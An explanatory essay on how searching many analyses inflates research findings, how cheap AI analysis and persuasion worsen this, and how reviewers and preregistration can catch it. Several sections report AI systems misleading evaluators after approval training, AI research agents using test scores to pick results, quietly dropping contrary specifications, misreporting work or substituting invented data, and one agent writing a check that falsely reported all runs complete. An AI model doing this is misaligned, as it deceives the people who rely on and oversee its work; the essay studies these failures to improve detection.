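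Repeated feedback may therefore help more than Enke's six practice rounds did, but readers of research rarely get such feedback. A parent who reads that tutoring adds 2.1 points will probably never learn that the true figure was 0.6.

In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found selection neglect, the failure to account for how data were selected, in an investment game where people learned from the outcomes of others. The error was worse when those others were more sophisticated. One explanation is that skilled investors reject more of the bad projects, so the outcomes people see are better than those of a typical project.

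In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory directly. Investors and advisers saw whether a hypothetical company had been profitable in each of ten years. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, and that its chance of a profitable year might have changed then. The adviser sent the investor three numbers: the year of the change and the chance of a profitable year before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor became optimistic, others if the investor became pessimistic, and others if the investor was accurate. Investors did not know which kind of adviser they had.

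Suppose the new chief executive really arrived in year 6 and had a 50% chance of success each year. An adviser who wants optimism might claim that the change came in year 3, which credits the new executive with more of the good years, and that the chance of success has been 72% since. To make this fit, the adviser would also understate how well the previous executive had done. Advisers in the experiment routinely adjusted the rest of the story in this way to support a biased forecast. Investors followed them, more so when the story fit the data better, even when they knew that the adviser had no more information than they did.

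In one part of the experiment, investors saw the true account next to one written by an adviser and had to pick the one closer to the truth. They picked the adviser's 49% of the time. Barron and Fries also tested three changes that might have protected investors, and none brought the average investor closer to the truth. Competition did help somewhat. When advisers faced a rival story that fit the data well, their own stories fit better and their forecasts were less biased.

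### How AI systems persuade

The advisers in these experiments were people who wrote one story at a time, whereas an AI system can write dozens of versions and keep the best. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects political opinions in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

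The models moved opinions by 10.6 points on average when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. No other strategy in the experiment, including storytelling and moral appeals, worked as well. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per claim. The strength of that relationship is uncertain because there were only eight strategies to compare, but other changes that increased the number of claims usually increased persuasion too.

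For the experiment closest to choosing among analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model, called a *reward model*, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies (20 in a later experiment), and the participant saw only the one that the reward model rated most persuasive. This increased the persuasive effect of two open models by 2.3 points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model from 2024.

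For commercial models, using a reward model to choose among replies added only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, so the reward model has less to choose from. Someone searching among highly correlated specifications is limited in the same way.

Greater persuasion usually came with some loss of accuracy. Another AI model with web access checked 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset of them.

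| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among replies, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy especially sharply. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated which combination of model, training and instructions would be most persuasive, and nearly 30% of the claims it produced were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

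The false claims were probably a by-product, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Choosing the most persuasive of 12 replies also reduced accuracy only slightly. This is more like a weak correlation between quality and appeal in the earlier example than the strongly negative one that would make selected reports worse than average.

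A fact-checker who rates claims one at a time cannot detect selection, because every claim in a report on the best of 729 tutoring specifications could be accurate.

Later work has confirmed that AI models persuade well but has cast doubt on whether more facts always help. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. In the first, a conversation with a model increased support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video of a human advocate. The comparison favored the models, because the conversations typically lasted seven turns and the video lasted a minute at most.

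Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues and found no overall benefit in that experiment. The instruction slightly helped Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. Using an AI analyst to persuade would therefore require finding the style that works for that particular AI, which a reward model can do automatically.

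Trust that an AI system has earned can also carry over to answers that don't deserve it. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), having been helpful earlier made AI advisers, but not human advisers, more persuasive. Human advisers showed the clearest advantage when they argued for true answers instead of false ones, and they were least successful when they argued for answers they correctly believed were false. A reader who has checked several reports from an AI analyst and found them sound may therefore be less careful with one that someone selected to persuade.

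### Training for approval, and debate

Two experiments from 2024, on models that are now far out of date, showed how much depends on the setting in which a judge hears a persuasive argument. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and gave people three to ten minutes per question to evaluate the models' answers to reading comprehension and programming questions. After training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks, and the evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. Rewarding approval was enough to cause this, even though nobody had asked the models to mislead.

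Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that persuasiveness can also help judges find the correct answer. Two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it before a judge who had not read the story. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. When the researchers optimized the debaters to be more persuasive, partly by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing, the judges became more accurate.

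The difference is that each debater had an opponent who had read the same story and could quote from it, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. One of the answers was also correct, and a skilled debater can argue better for a correct answer than for a wrong one. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, by contrast, both persuaders can reinterpret the data however they like, and the audience cannot check what they say against a text. When someone reports a tutoring result selected from 729 specifications, readers usually do not hear from any opponent, let alone one who has seen the other 728 results.

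### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested how readers respond to a data analysis that a person or an AI system selected from many because it was persuasive. Participants saw selected numbers in Enke's study, invented explanations in Barron and Fries's study, and selected political arguments in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

*Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026) covers a similar subject. It deals with public-health dashboards and investment sites that let users pick the period, the scale and the items to compare. A user can adjust these until a stock looks exceptionally good, then share that view on social media. But choosing a view of the data involves fewer decisions than choosing a specification, and anyone with access to the same site can try the other settings.

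Researchers could test directly whether readers neglect selection by showing three groups the same report that tutoring adds 2.1 points. They could tell one group that the analyst ran only that specification, another that it was the best of 729, and the third nothing. If the third group believed the report as much as the first, its members would be neglecting selection. The second group would show how much readers discount a result when they know the size of the search. Enke's reminder removed only about half of the neglect among people who knew exactly how many numbers were missing, which suggests that the second group would discount the result too little.

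## What selection leaves visible in the finished paper

Even readers who remember to ask about missing analyses often have only the finished paper to consult. Selection is easier to see across a literature than in one paper, because hundreds of papers on the same data can form patterns that honest analysis would be unlikely to produce.

### Hundreds of papers from one health survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects data from interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests on about 10,000 Americans every two years. Anyone can download the data, and free packages load them directly into statistical software. The release for 2021 to 2023 has more than 700 variables, which make about 245,000 pairs. If no variable were related to any other, more than 12,000 of those pairs would still be significant at the 0.05 level by chance.

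Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers published between January 2014 and October 9, 2024 that used the survey to link a single factor to a health condition. The count averaged about four a year until 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to that date. Their search required certain words in the title, so it probably missed many similar papers. Byrne and Stender (2025) report in *More science friction for less science fiction* that some journals found such submissions overwhelming.

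Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers that each linked it to something, from blood cadmium to poor dental health. None corrected for the other 27. Suchak and colleagues did so with a method that limits the *false discovery rate*, the share of false findings among those declared significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts the one in position $i$ out of $m$ to

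$$p_{\text{adjusted}}=p\times\frac{m}{i}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

With 28 tests, this correction multiplies each p-value by about 110 and divides it by its rank, counting from the smallest. Only 13 of the 28 findings remained significant. The 13th smallest p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.017, which is still significant, but the 15th rises from 0.008 to 0.059, which is not.

But 28 is only the number of published papers, and nobody knows how many other factors researchers tried and dropped. If they had tried 280, the multiplier would be about 1,740 instead of 110, and the p-value of 0.002 would become 0.27.

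Suchak and colleagues also looked for papers that used only part of the available data without explaining why. Fourteen of the papers studied the same blood marker of inflammation, and by their count ten of these left out years for which the survey had the necessary data. Two papers that linked the marker to diabetes used different years, 2003 to 2018 in one and 2017 to 2020 in the other, although data existed for 1999 to 2020.

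The ten surveys from 1999 to 2018 can form 55 unbroken periods, so an author with a disappointing result from one has 54 others to try. A reader can see that a paper covers an odd period, but not whether its authors tried others. The most common period, 2007 to 2018, appeared in 28 of the 341 papers, possibly for the innocent reason that authors were copying one another's methods. Suchak and colleagues concluded that it was impossible to know which authors had chosen a hypothesis after seeing the results.

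### How much of the rise AI explains

Suchak and colleagues inferred AI's role from the timing of the increase and from how easily AI tools can automate such papers. They did not measure how many authors used AI, and the timing fits only partly, because the number of papers grew about as fast before ChatGPT as after it. Their yearly figures imply about 11 papers in 2021, so the count tripled in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year. The count then grew about two and a half times in 2023 and was on course to triple again in 2024.

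The share of papers with a primary author based in China also rose, from two of the 25 published before 2021 to 292 of the 316 published since. Suchak and colleagues suggest that publishing incentives in China may have contributed, or that a few small groups produced many of the papers. They also suspect *paper mills*, businesses that covertly sell low-quality or fabricated papers. Language models may have sustained the growth by making papers easier to write, but these counts cannot separate that effect from the others.

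In the follow-up *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) looked for NHANES papers that repeated the same pairing of a factor and a condition. They found 411, covering 156 pairings. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. To see whether language models could produce such papers, the team had models rewrite three published studies and then adjusted the numbers, which took about two hours per paper. Plagiarism software found no more than 5% overlap with any single source, too little to trigger a warning. The test shows that AI can produce undetected duplicates, but Maupin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how authors produced the 411.

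Repetition can also make a weak result look well established. Maupin and colleagues found three NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D to depression, and a more careful analysis in which the link vanished after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations, and the more careful one had two. A reader who went by the number of papers or citations would trust the wrong result.

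### A theory for every result

*HARKing*, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means writing a hypothesis to fit a result and presenting it as if it had come first. Norbert Kerr named the practice in 1998. It misleads readers into giving a theory credit for a prediction that could have failed, when the result was already known.

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, automated HARKing to show how easy it had become. They started with 31,460 possible predictors of stock returns, each made by combining items from company accounts. Removing duplicates and predictors with too little data left 17,074. Of these, 7,102 passed a first test at the 5% level. Stricter ways of grouping the stocks cut the number to 640, and allowing for six known influences on returns cut it to 183. After a comparison with more than 200 published predictors, 96 remained.

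GPT-3.5 gave each predictor an academic-sounding name, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three papers about it, 288 in all. The instructions set aside about 300 words of each introduction for "hypothesis development", in which the model proposed an economic reason for the result. The three papers on each predictor gave three different reasons for the same numbers. Some papers also cited studies that did not exist. Those models are now far out of date, and newer ones would probably invent fewer citations, which would remove one of the few visible signs of how the papers were produced.

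Comparing the three versions would show that the theory came last, but a reader with only one sees a hypothesis, a test and a result that confirms it. The persuader in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model has the same advantage of fitting a story to data already seen. Checking the statistics would not reveal the problem, because the predictor did pass a demanding series of tests. The reader would also need to know that another 16,978 predictors had failed or been set aside.

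Novy-Marx and Velikov do not condemn all theorizing after the fact, which they point out has always been part of science. According to legend, Newton saw the apple fall before he had a theory to explain it. They also cite evidence that predictors from peer-reviewed papers and predictors from data mining both kept only about half their power in later data. If so, the theories in finance papers have offered little protection against chance findings. A theory devised after the result can still earn credit by predicting something new that could turn out to be false.

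### Why bunching tests miss a search for the best result

The most familiar sign of p-hacking is an excess of results that barely reach significance. Tests for this *bunching* assume that the 0.05 cutoff is arbitrary, so without selection, a large collection of results should show no sudden jump in the number of p-values there.

One kind of test compares the number of results just above and just below the significance threshold. Suppose 400 results have z-scores in a narrow band around 1.96. Without selection, about 200 should fall on each side. A count of 250 on the significant side would be five standard deviations above the expected number.

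Such a jump can also appear because journals reject insignificant results. In *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues separated the two causes by examining papers as first submitted. They found that the bunching was already there and that peer review had little effect on it overall. Editors' early rejections removed some marginally significant papers, while reviewers favored significant results. Much of the selection must therefore have happened before submission.

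Another kind of test checks whether significant p-values are more common just under 0.05 than a little lower. This works for slow p-hacking, because an analyst who drops one participant at a time changes the p-value slightly with each try and usually stops just under 0.05. In fast p-hacking, each try gives a p-value unrelated to the last, and the average change between tries is 33 percentage points, according to Data Colada, a blog on research methods. The first significant result can fall anywhere below 0.05, so p-values don't cluster just under the threshold.

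Both kinds of test can miss an analyst who ignores the threshold and keeps the best result. The table shows where the reported p-values would fall in 1,000 studies of a treatment with no effect, if every try were independent. In the third column, the analyst stops at the first significant result and reports the last try if none is significant.

| Reported p-value | One test | First significant of up to 10 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
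|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 10 | 80 | 96 | 634 |
| 0.03 to 0.04 | 10 | 80 | 73 | 31 |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 10 | 80 | 66 | 11 |
| 0.05 to 0.06 | 10 | 6 | 60 | 4 |

Stopping at the first significant result produces an obvious drop at 0.05, from 80 studies to six. Keeping the best of ten analyses produces no sudden drop. With the best of 100, the number of studies falls steeply as p-values rise, but by the same proportion on both sides of the threshold, and nearly two-thirds of the p-values are below 0.01. A literature about a strong real effect would look like this too. Correlated specifications would make the pattern less extreme without creating a jump at 0.05. Cheap analysis thus makes bunching tests less useful, because an analyst who can easily keep searching has no reason to stop at a barely significant result.

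Bunching tests can also raise false alarms, as an examination of 651 papers written by AI agents illustrates. The papers come from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, whose agents estimate the effects of real policies and write complete papers without human guidance. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) describes the project as an open platform developed by the Social Catalyst Lab. According to Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*, the economist Scott Cunningham used Claude Code to collect the papers and sent them to OpenAI for analysis.

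Cunningham had GPT-4o classify the papers' methods, figures and tables. The agents overwhelmingly used *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes over time between places with and without a policy. They also named the quantities they were estimating and imitated the visual style of economics papers. Cunningham at first also reported signs of p-hacking. According to *Scott's Mixtape*, Personal Learnings' notes on Cunningham's newsletter, Cunningham later retracted that claim because rounding had produced the pattern.

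Rounding can do this because papers usually print an estimate and its standard error instead of a z-score. If a paper prints an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, their ratio is 2.00, just above the threshold of 1.96. But the unrounded numbers could be 0.016 and 0.014, which give a z-score of 1.1, or 0.024 and 0.006, which give 4.0. If many papers round to so few digits, z-scores pile up at exactly 2 without any p-hacking. The 651 papers therefore provide no good evidence that the agents p-hacked, but they also don't show that the agents reported everything they tried.

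### Reviewing a single report

A single paper has too few results for a bunching test, so its reviewer has to judge the analysis itself. Miao and colleagues tested how the reports from their persona experiment would fare in such a review. They gave a reviewer the question, a description of the data and a summary of the specification, covering the outcome, sample, controls, model and method of calculating standard errors. The reviewer had to decide whether the specification contained an error so serious that nobody should trust the estimate.

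An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%. It passed reports on opposing sides of each question at similar rates, so reports that contradicted each other looked about equally sound. To check the AI reviewer's judgment, Miao and colleagues gave 40 of the analyses to people with doctoral-level training in statistics, who weren't told that an AI had written them. Three people reviewed each analysis, and at least two of the three passed it in 31 of the 40 cases.

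The human reviewers often disagreed. They passed 69% of the analyses on average, and their agreement score implies that two people judging the same analysis reached the same verdict about 60% of the time. They would have agreed 57% of the time if each had passed 69% of the analyses at random. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses. A reviewer's approval was therefore weak evidence even that an analysis had no serious errors.

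The pass rates also don't measure how well reviewers detect selection. Miao and colleagues asked the reviewers only about errors and did not tell them that each agent had chosen from 100 specifications.

### Looking for the best of several trials

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests more directly whether a reviewer can detect selection. It studies Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from the initial idea to the finished paper. Researchers in this field develop a method on one part of the data and measure its accuracy on another part, the *test set*. The test score is trustworthy only if the researchers did not use it to choose among versions of the method.

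Both systems produce several candidate projects and pick the most promising in a scoring step that had access to the test scores. To find out whether those scores influenced the choice, Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates whose test scores matched their ranking in development. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate in development had the worst test score. Each system chose 200 times under each condition.

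| System and test scores | Chose the best in development | Chose the worst in development |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original scores | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed scores | 31.5% | 49% |

The developers of both systems had given the scoring step access to numbers it should not have used, though nobody had asked either system to look for flattering results. The experiment does not show how much this access inflated the results in actual papers, where test and development scores usually agree much better than in the reversed sets.

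Luo and colleagues then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for four kinds of fault, including reporting the best of several trials. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Across all four faults, the model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and the logs of everything the system had done.

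Given only the paper, the model flagged 32% of the projects that had reported selectively and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not. With the code and logs as well, it flagged 67% and 27%. If half the projects reported selectively, a flag based on the paper alone raises the probability of selective reporting from 50% to only 56%, while a flag based on the full record raises it to 71%. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes with the logs, but no model can find trials that the paper leaves out.

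Some faults were visible in the finished paper. In another test, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test data, so an honest method could be expected to reach at most about 80% or 70% accuracy. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth, so anyone who knew the limit could tell from the paper that something was wrong. The system had replaced the data with smaller or invented datasets, and it sometimes left this out of its papers.

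### When the paper does not describe the work

In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, most reports passed review as sound analyses. When AI agents take on longer and harder research tasks, they often write papers that do not match what they did. For *Into the Unknown*, a project led from Carnegie Mellon University, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists for unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Most of the scientists were connected to US national laboratories. Nine AI agents then attempted each follow-up. The scientists specified what a successful paper had to contain, and the agents were given these conditions in advance.

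None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers, the description did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the agent's records, and 68 papers reported work that the agent had not completed. A paper could have several of these defects. In 23 papers, the agent used held-out data during development, which is the defect closest to the kind of selection that Luo and colleagues tested.

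Most of these failures were misreporting rather than sound analyses chosen for their results. They still matter for detecting selection, because a reviewer who reads only the paper cannot compare its claims with the code or the records, both of which the judge in this experiment had.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents passed on none. A single failed item was enough to fail a paper, but 104 papers would have failed even if passing had required only 90% of the items.

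GPT-6 Astra, the model that came first, was also the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another developer regrade 30 of the papers. That model ranked the developers' groups of agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The exact number of failures therefore depends on the judge, and the sample was too small to rule out favoritism.

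Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Searching the files for the printed number would therefore have wrongly approved 87–95% of them. A reviewer has to establish which run produced a number, which can be difficult even with all the files.

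Agents may report a number from the wrong run by accident, but they also choose runs because of their results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 case study in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Without the selection, little of their claimed improvement remained.

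### What a reviewer needs the record for

A careful reader can still learn a lot from a paper alone. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers, for example, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a printed average of 3.47 is impossible. Software can also recompute p-values from the other statistics in a paper. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, one such program checked about 250,000 p-values in psychology and flagged at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Readers can also notice an unexplained gap in the years covered, a missing control, or a theory that fits suspiciously well.

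A tutoring report based on the best of 729 specifications could pass all of these checks. The table shows what a reviewer can usually establish with each kind of material.

| What the reviewer wants to know | Paper alone | With code and data | With a complete log too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the printed numbers consistent? | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Is the method defensible? | Often, though reviewers disagree | Usually | Usually |
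| Did the authors run the analysis they describe? | No | Usually | Yes |
| Would other reasonable specifications agree? | No | Yes, by running them | Yes, by running them |
| How many specifications did the authors try? | Only if they disclose it | No | Yes |
| Did the hypothesis come before the result? | No | No | Often |

Sharing the code and data, which many journals already require, lets a reviewer check whether a result is fragile, but not whether the authors searched for it, because they can leave out the code for the specifications they abandoned. A reviewer would need a record of those specifications to tell.

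AI agents can keep such a record automatically. In another of Cunningham's experiments, 300 Claude agents estimated how minimum wages affect employment, and some received a nudge toward a particular answer. According to Personal Learnings, Claude Code's log files showed the nudged agents quietly abandoning specifications that contradicted the nudge. A referee with only the finished paper would not have known those specifications existed.

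A log is useful only if it is complete. Lee and colleagues required agents to submit files such as time-stamped plans, training logs and records of attempted work, but 128 of the 135 submissions did not meet this requirement. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against the schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments were never run.

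Even a perfect log of one session cannot reveal that the user ran nine others and submitted the one with the best result.

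## Committing to an analysis in advance

Readers cannot recover the specifications that an author tried and left out, but the author can choose a specification before seeing any results. A p-value of 0.02 then has its standard meaning: if there were no effect, a result at least this extreme would occur 2% of the time.

Researchers usually prove that they planned an analysis before knowing its results by preregistering it, which means posting a time-stamped public record of the hypothesis and analysis plan. Medical researchers adopted the practice first. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries, and a general registry run by the Open Science Framework has more than 100,000.

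### Registrations, plans and registered reports

The American Economic Association's registry for randomized trials requires only an outline of the study. About half of researchers add a *pre-analysis plan*, which sets out which hypotheses they will test and how. Without such a plan, registration makes it harder to hide a whole study or swap its main outcome for another, but it does little to stop the author from choosing the controls, exclusions and model after seeing how each affects the estimate.

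A detailed plan removes those choices if the author follows it and somebody checks. Journals can still publish only the planned analyses that reached statistical significance.

A *registered report* also addresses the journal's selection of papers by their results. As *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) explains, researchers submit their question and methods before collecting data. If reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper regardless of the results, provided the researchers follow their plan. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval. The psychology journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. The remaining risk is that the researchers and reviewers agreed on a poor specification.

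### A vague plan and a specific one

Suppose the school district registers a plan before anyone has seen the exam scores. Both plans below would count as preregistration.

| Choice | Vague plan | Specific plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as tutored | Pupils who took part | Pupils with at least 5 sessions |
| Outcome | Mathematics achievement | Points on the final exam |
| Pupils who missed the exam | Handle missing data appropriately | Leave them out |
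| Extreme scores | Remove outliers if necessary | Keep them |
| Controls | Relevant pupil characteristics | Last year's score and family income |
| Comparison group | Similar pupils | Untutored pupils in the same school |
| Period | Recent years | Latest year |
| What counts as support | A positive effect | An estimate above zero with a two-sided p-value below 0.05 |

The vague plan allows all 729 specifications from the earlier example, and others that use a different outcome, while the specific plan allows only one. Most real plans fall in between, and the earlier model of correlated specifications gives an idea of how much each gap in a plan matters. The table assumes that tutoring does nothing, that any two specifications have a correlation of 0.9, and that the author searches every specification the plan allows.

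| Choices left open | Specifications allowed | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% |
| One | 3 | 8% |
| Two | 9 | 12% |
| Three | 27 | 17% |
| All six | 729 | 31% |

A plan that fixes four of the six choices therefore removes most of the problem, but the two choices left open still more than double the false-positive rate. A good plan also covers what the author will do if something goes wrong, for example if only 12 pupils attend five sessions.

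### Do preregistered studies find less?

If preregistration stops authors from turning disappointing results into positive ones, preregistered studies should support their hypotheses less often. Researchers have tested this in several fields, under registration systems that differ widely in strictness.

Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and 152 ordinary papers. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, studied a registry for parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities. Its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and ask for revisions to nearly all. Once testing starts, researchers cannot change or withdraw their plans.

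The other two comparisons mostly involve registration without such review. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science papers published in 2024, of which 10% were preregistered. *Preregistration in practice* (Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) paired 193 psychology studies that had earned a prize or badge for preregistration with 193 related studies that were not preregistered.

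| Comparison | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, other |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues: registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Wiseman and Watt: reviewed registry | 16% | 47% |
| Bennett and colleagues: mostly ordinary registration | 46% | 57% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues: ordinary registration | About 68% | About 68% |

The gap is large where somebody reviewed the plan and small or absent where no review was required. Wiseman and Watt also conclude that registries work only with real scrutiny and transparency. But researchers were not randomly assigned to preregister. Those who choose a registered report may be testing riskier ideas, and the fields differ in many other ways. Randomized evidence is scarce for open-science measures in general. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (2025) found 105 studies of such measures,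 only five of which were randomized experiments.

Parapsychology is a useful test case because most scientists doubt that there is any effect to find. If there is none, sound tests at the usual threshold should be positive about 5% of the time. The unregistered studies were positive in 47% of cases and the registered ones in 16%. Preregistration seems to have removed much, but not all, of the excess. Wiseman and Watt note that a plan cannot fix faults such as participants picking up the answer through their ordinary senses. Of the 53 confirmatory studies in the registry, eight had yet to report results and five had stopped early, so some negative findings may also be missing.

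The clearest comparison between registering a trial and planning its analysis comes from economics. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomized trials in 15 leading journals. Of these papers, 83 reported trials that were registered before they ended, and 44 of those had a plan attached to the registration. Brodeur and colleagues then tested for bunching near the 5% significance threshold.

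Registration by itself made no detectable difference. But among registered trials, the share of these borderline results that reached significance was about 10 percentage points lower in trials with an analysis plan. In trials with a plan, significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, compared with 2.09 times in registered trials without one.

This evidence supports plans less than it first appears to. The difference vanished at the 10% threshold, and trials with a plan did not differ significantly from unregistered trials. Tests for bunching also do not detect when researchers search for the best result. The papers date from 2018 to 2021, when few economists could have run hundreds of specifications in 15 minutes.

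### Plans that nobody checks

The effects are modest partly because many authors do not follow their plans. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. More than half of the studies left out at least one registered hypothesis, more than half added one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. In sports science, Bennett and colleagues found 134 preregistered papers that stated a hypothesis. In 93 of them, the registration had a different hypothesis or none.

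Plans are also often too vague to constrain the analysis. Brodeur and colleagues contrast registrations that promise to study "health outcomes" with ones that specify the incidence of cardiac arrest. Even so, about a third of the estimates in registered papers used outcomes that the registration did not mention. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024) looked at 300 studies and found that plans often lacked detail and that researchers frequently departed from them without saying so. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues report that the mismatches mostly concerned data collection, statistical models and rules for excluding data. The last two are choices that researchers vary in a specification search.

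A departure from a preregistered plan can be harmless or even an improvement. Bennett and colleagues preregistered their own study and then found far fewer articles than expected in the lowest-ranked journals, so they merged two groups of journals for the analysis. They disclosed the change and also published the originally planned analysis, so readers can judge whether the change mattered.

Few reviewers would notice an undisclosed departure from a registered plan. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registration in the previous two years. Comparing a plan with a paper line by line is slow, so Cummins and colleagues built the RegCheck software to speed it up. The user lists what to compare, such as sample size or primary outcome. The software finds the relevant passages in both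 documents, and a language model assesses whether they match. The user sees the original passages and can override its assessment. Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating how accurate the software is.

Checking a paper against its analysis plan is one place where cheap AI helps the reader more than the author. But a tool like RegCheck can only find differences between the plan and the paper, so it can't detect whether the author tried many analyses before writing the plan.

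### Registering the winner

Preregistration was designed for experiments, in which researchers register their analysis before the data exist. With existing data, an author can run every specification first and register the best one. For the tutoring data, the search would cost about $12. The author could finish it in the morning, register the winning specification at noon, and rerun it that afternoon. The time stamp would be genuine, the paper would match the plan exactly, and readers would trust the result more because of the registration.

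An honest author has trouble proving that they wrote their plan before analyzing the data. Brodeur and colleagues posted a plan for their study after collecting the test results. They say they had not yet analyzed those results, but they ask readers to treat the study as exploratory because they cannot prove it. Researchers who use existing data seldom preregister their analyses. Bennett and colleagues cite a review which found that 1.3% of 156 papers based on one large Norwegian health study were preregistered.

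Fast experiments have the same weakness. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a project on shrinking language models in which both pilot experiments, including the written verdicts, took about 15 minutes. The plans were time-stamped earlier the same day, and the project also had a program meant to block publication of any paper without an earlier plan. The paper describes the time stamp as "a record, not a gate". It makes later changes to the prediction visible, but it cannot rule out an unrecorded trial run when an experiment takes only minutes, even if there is no reason to suspect one.

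A partial remedy is for the data holder to release the outcome data only after researchers register their analysis plan. The school district could give researchers the attendance records, family incomes and last year's scores, then hand over the final exam scores once a plan is public. The researchers could write and test their code without being able to search for a favorable result. This requires a data holder with no stake in the answer, and the district may have one. It also can't work for data that are already public, such as the health survey behind the 341 formulaic papers.

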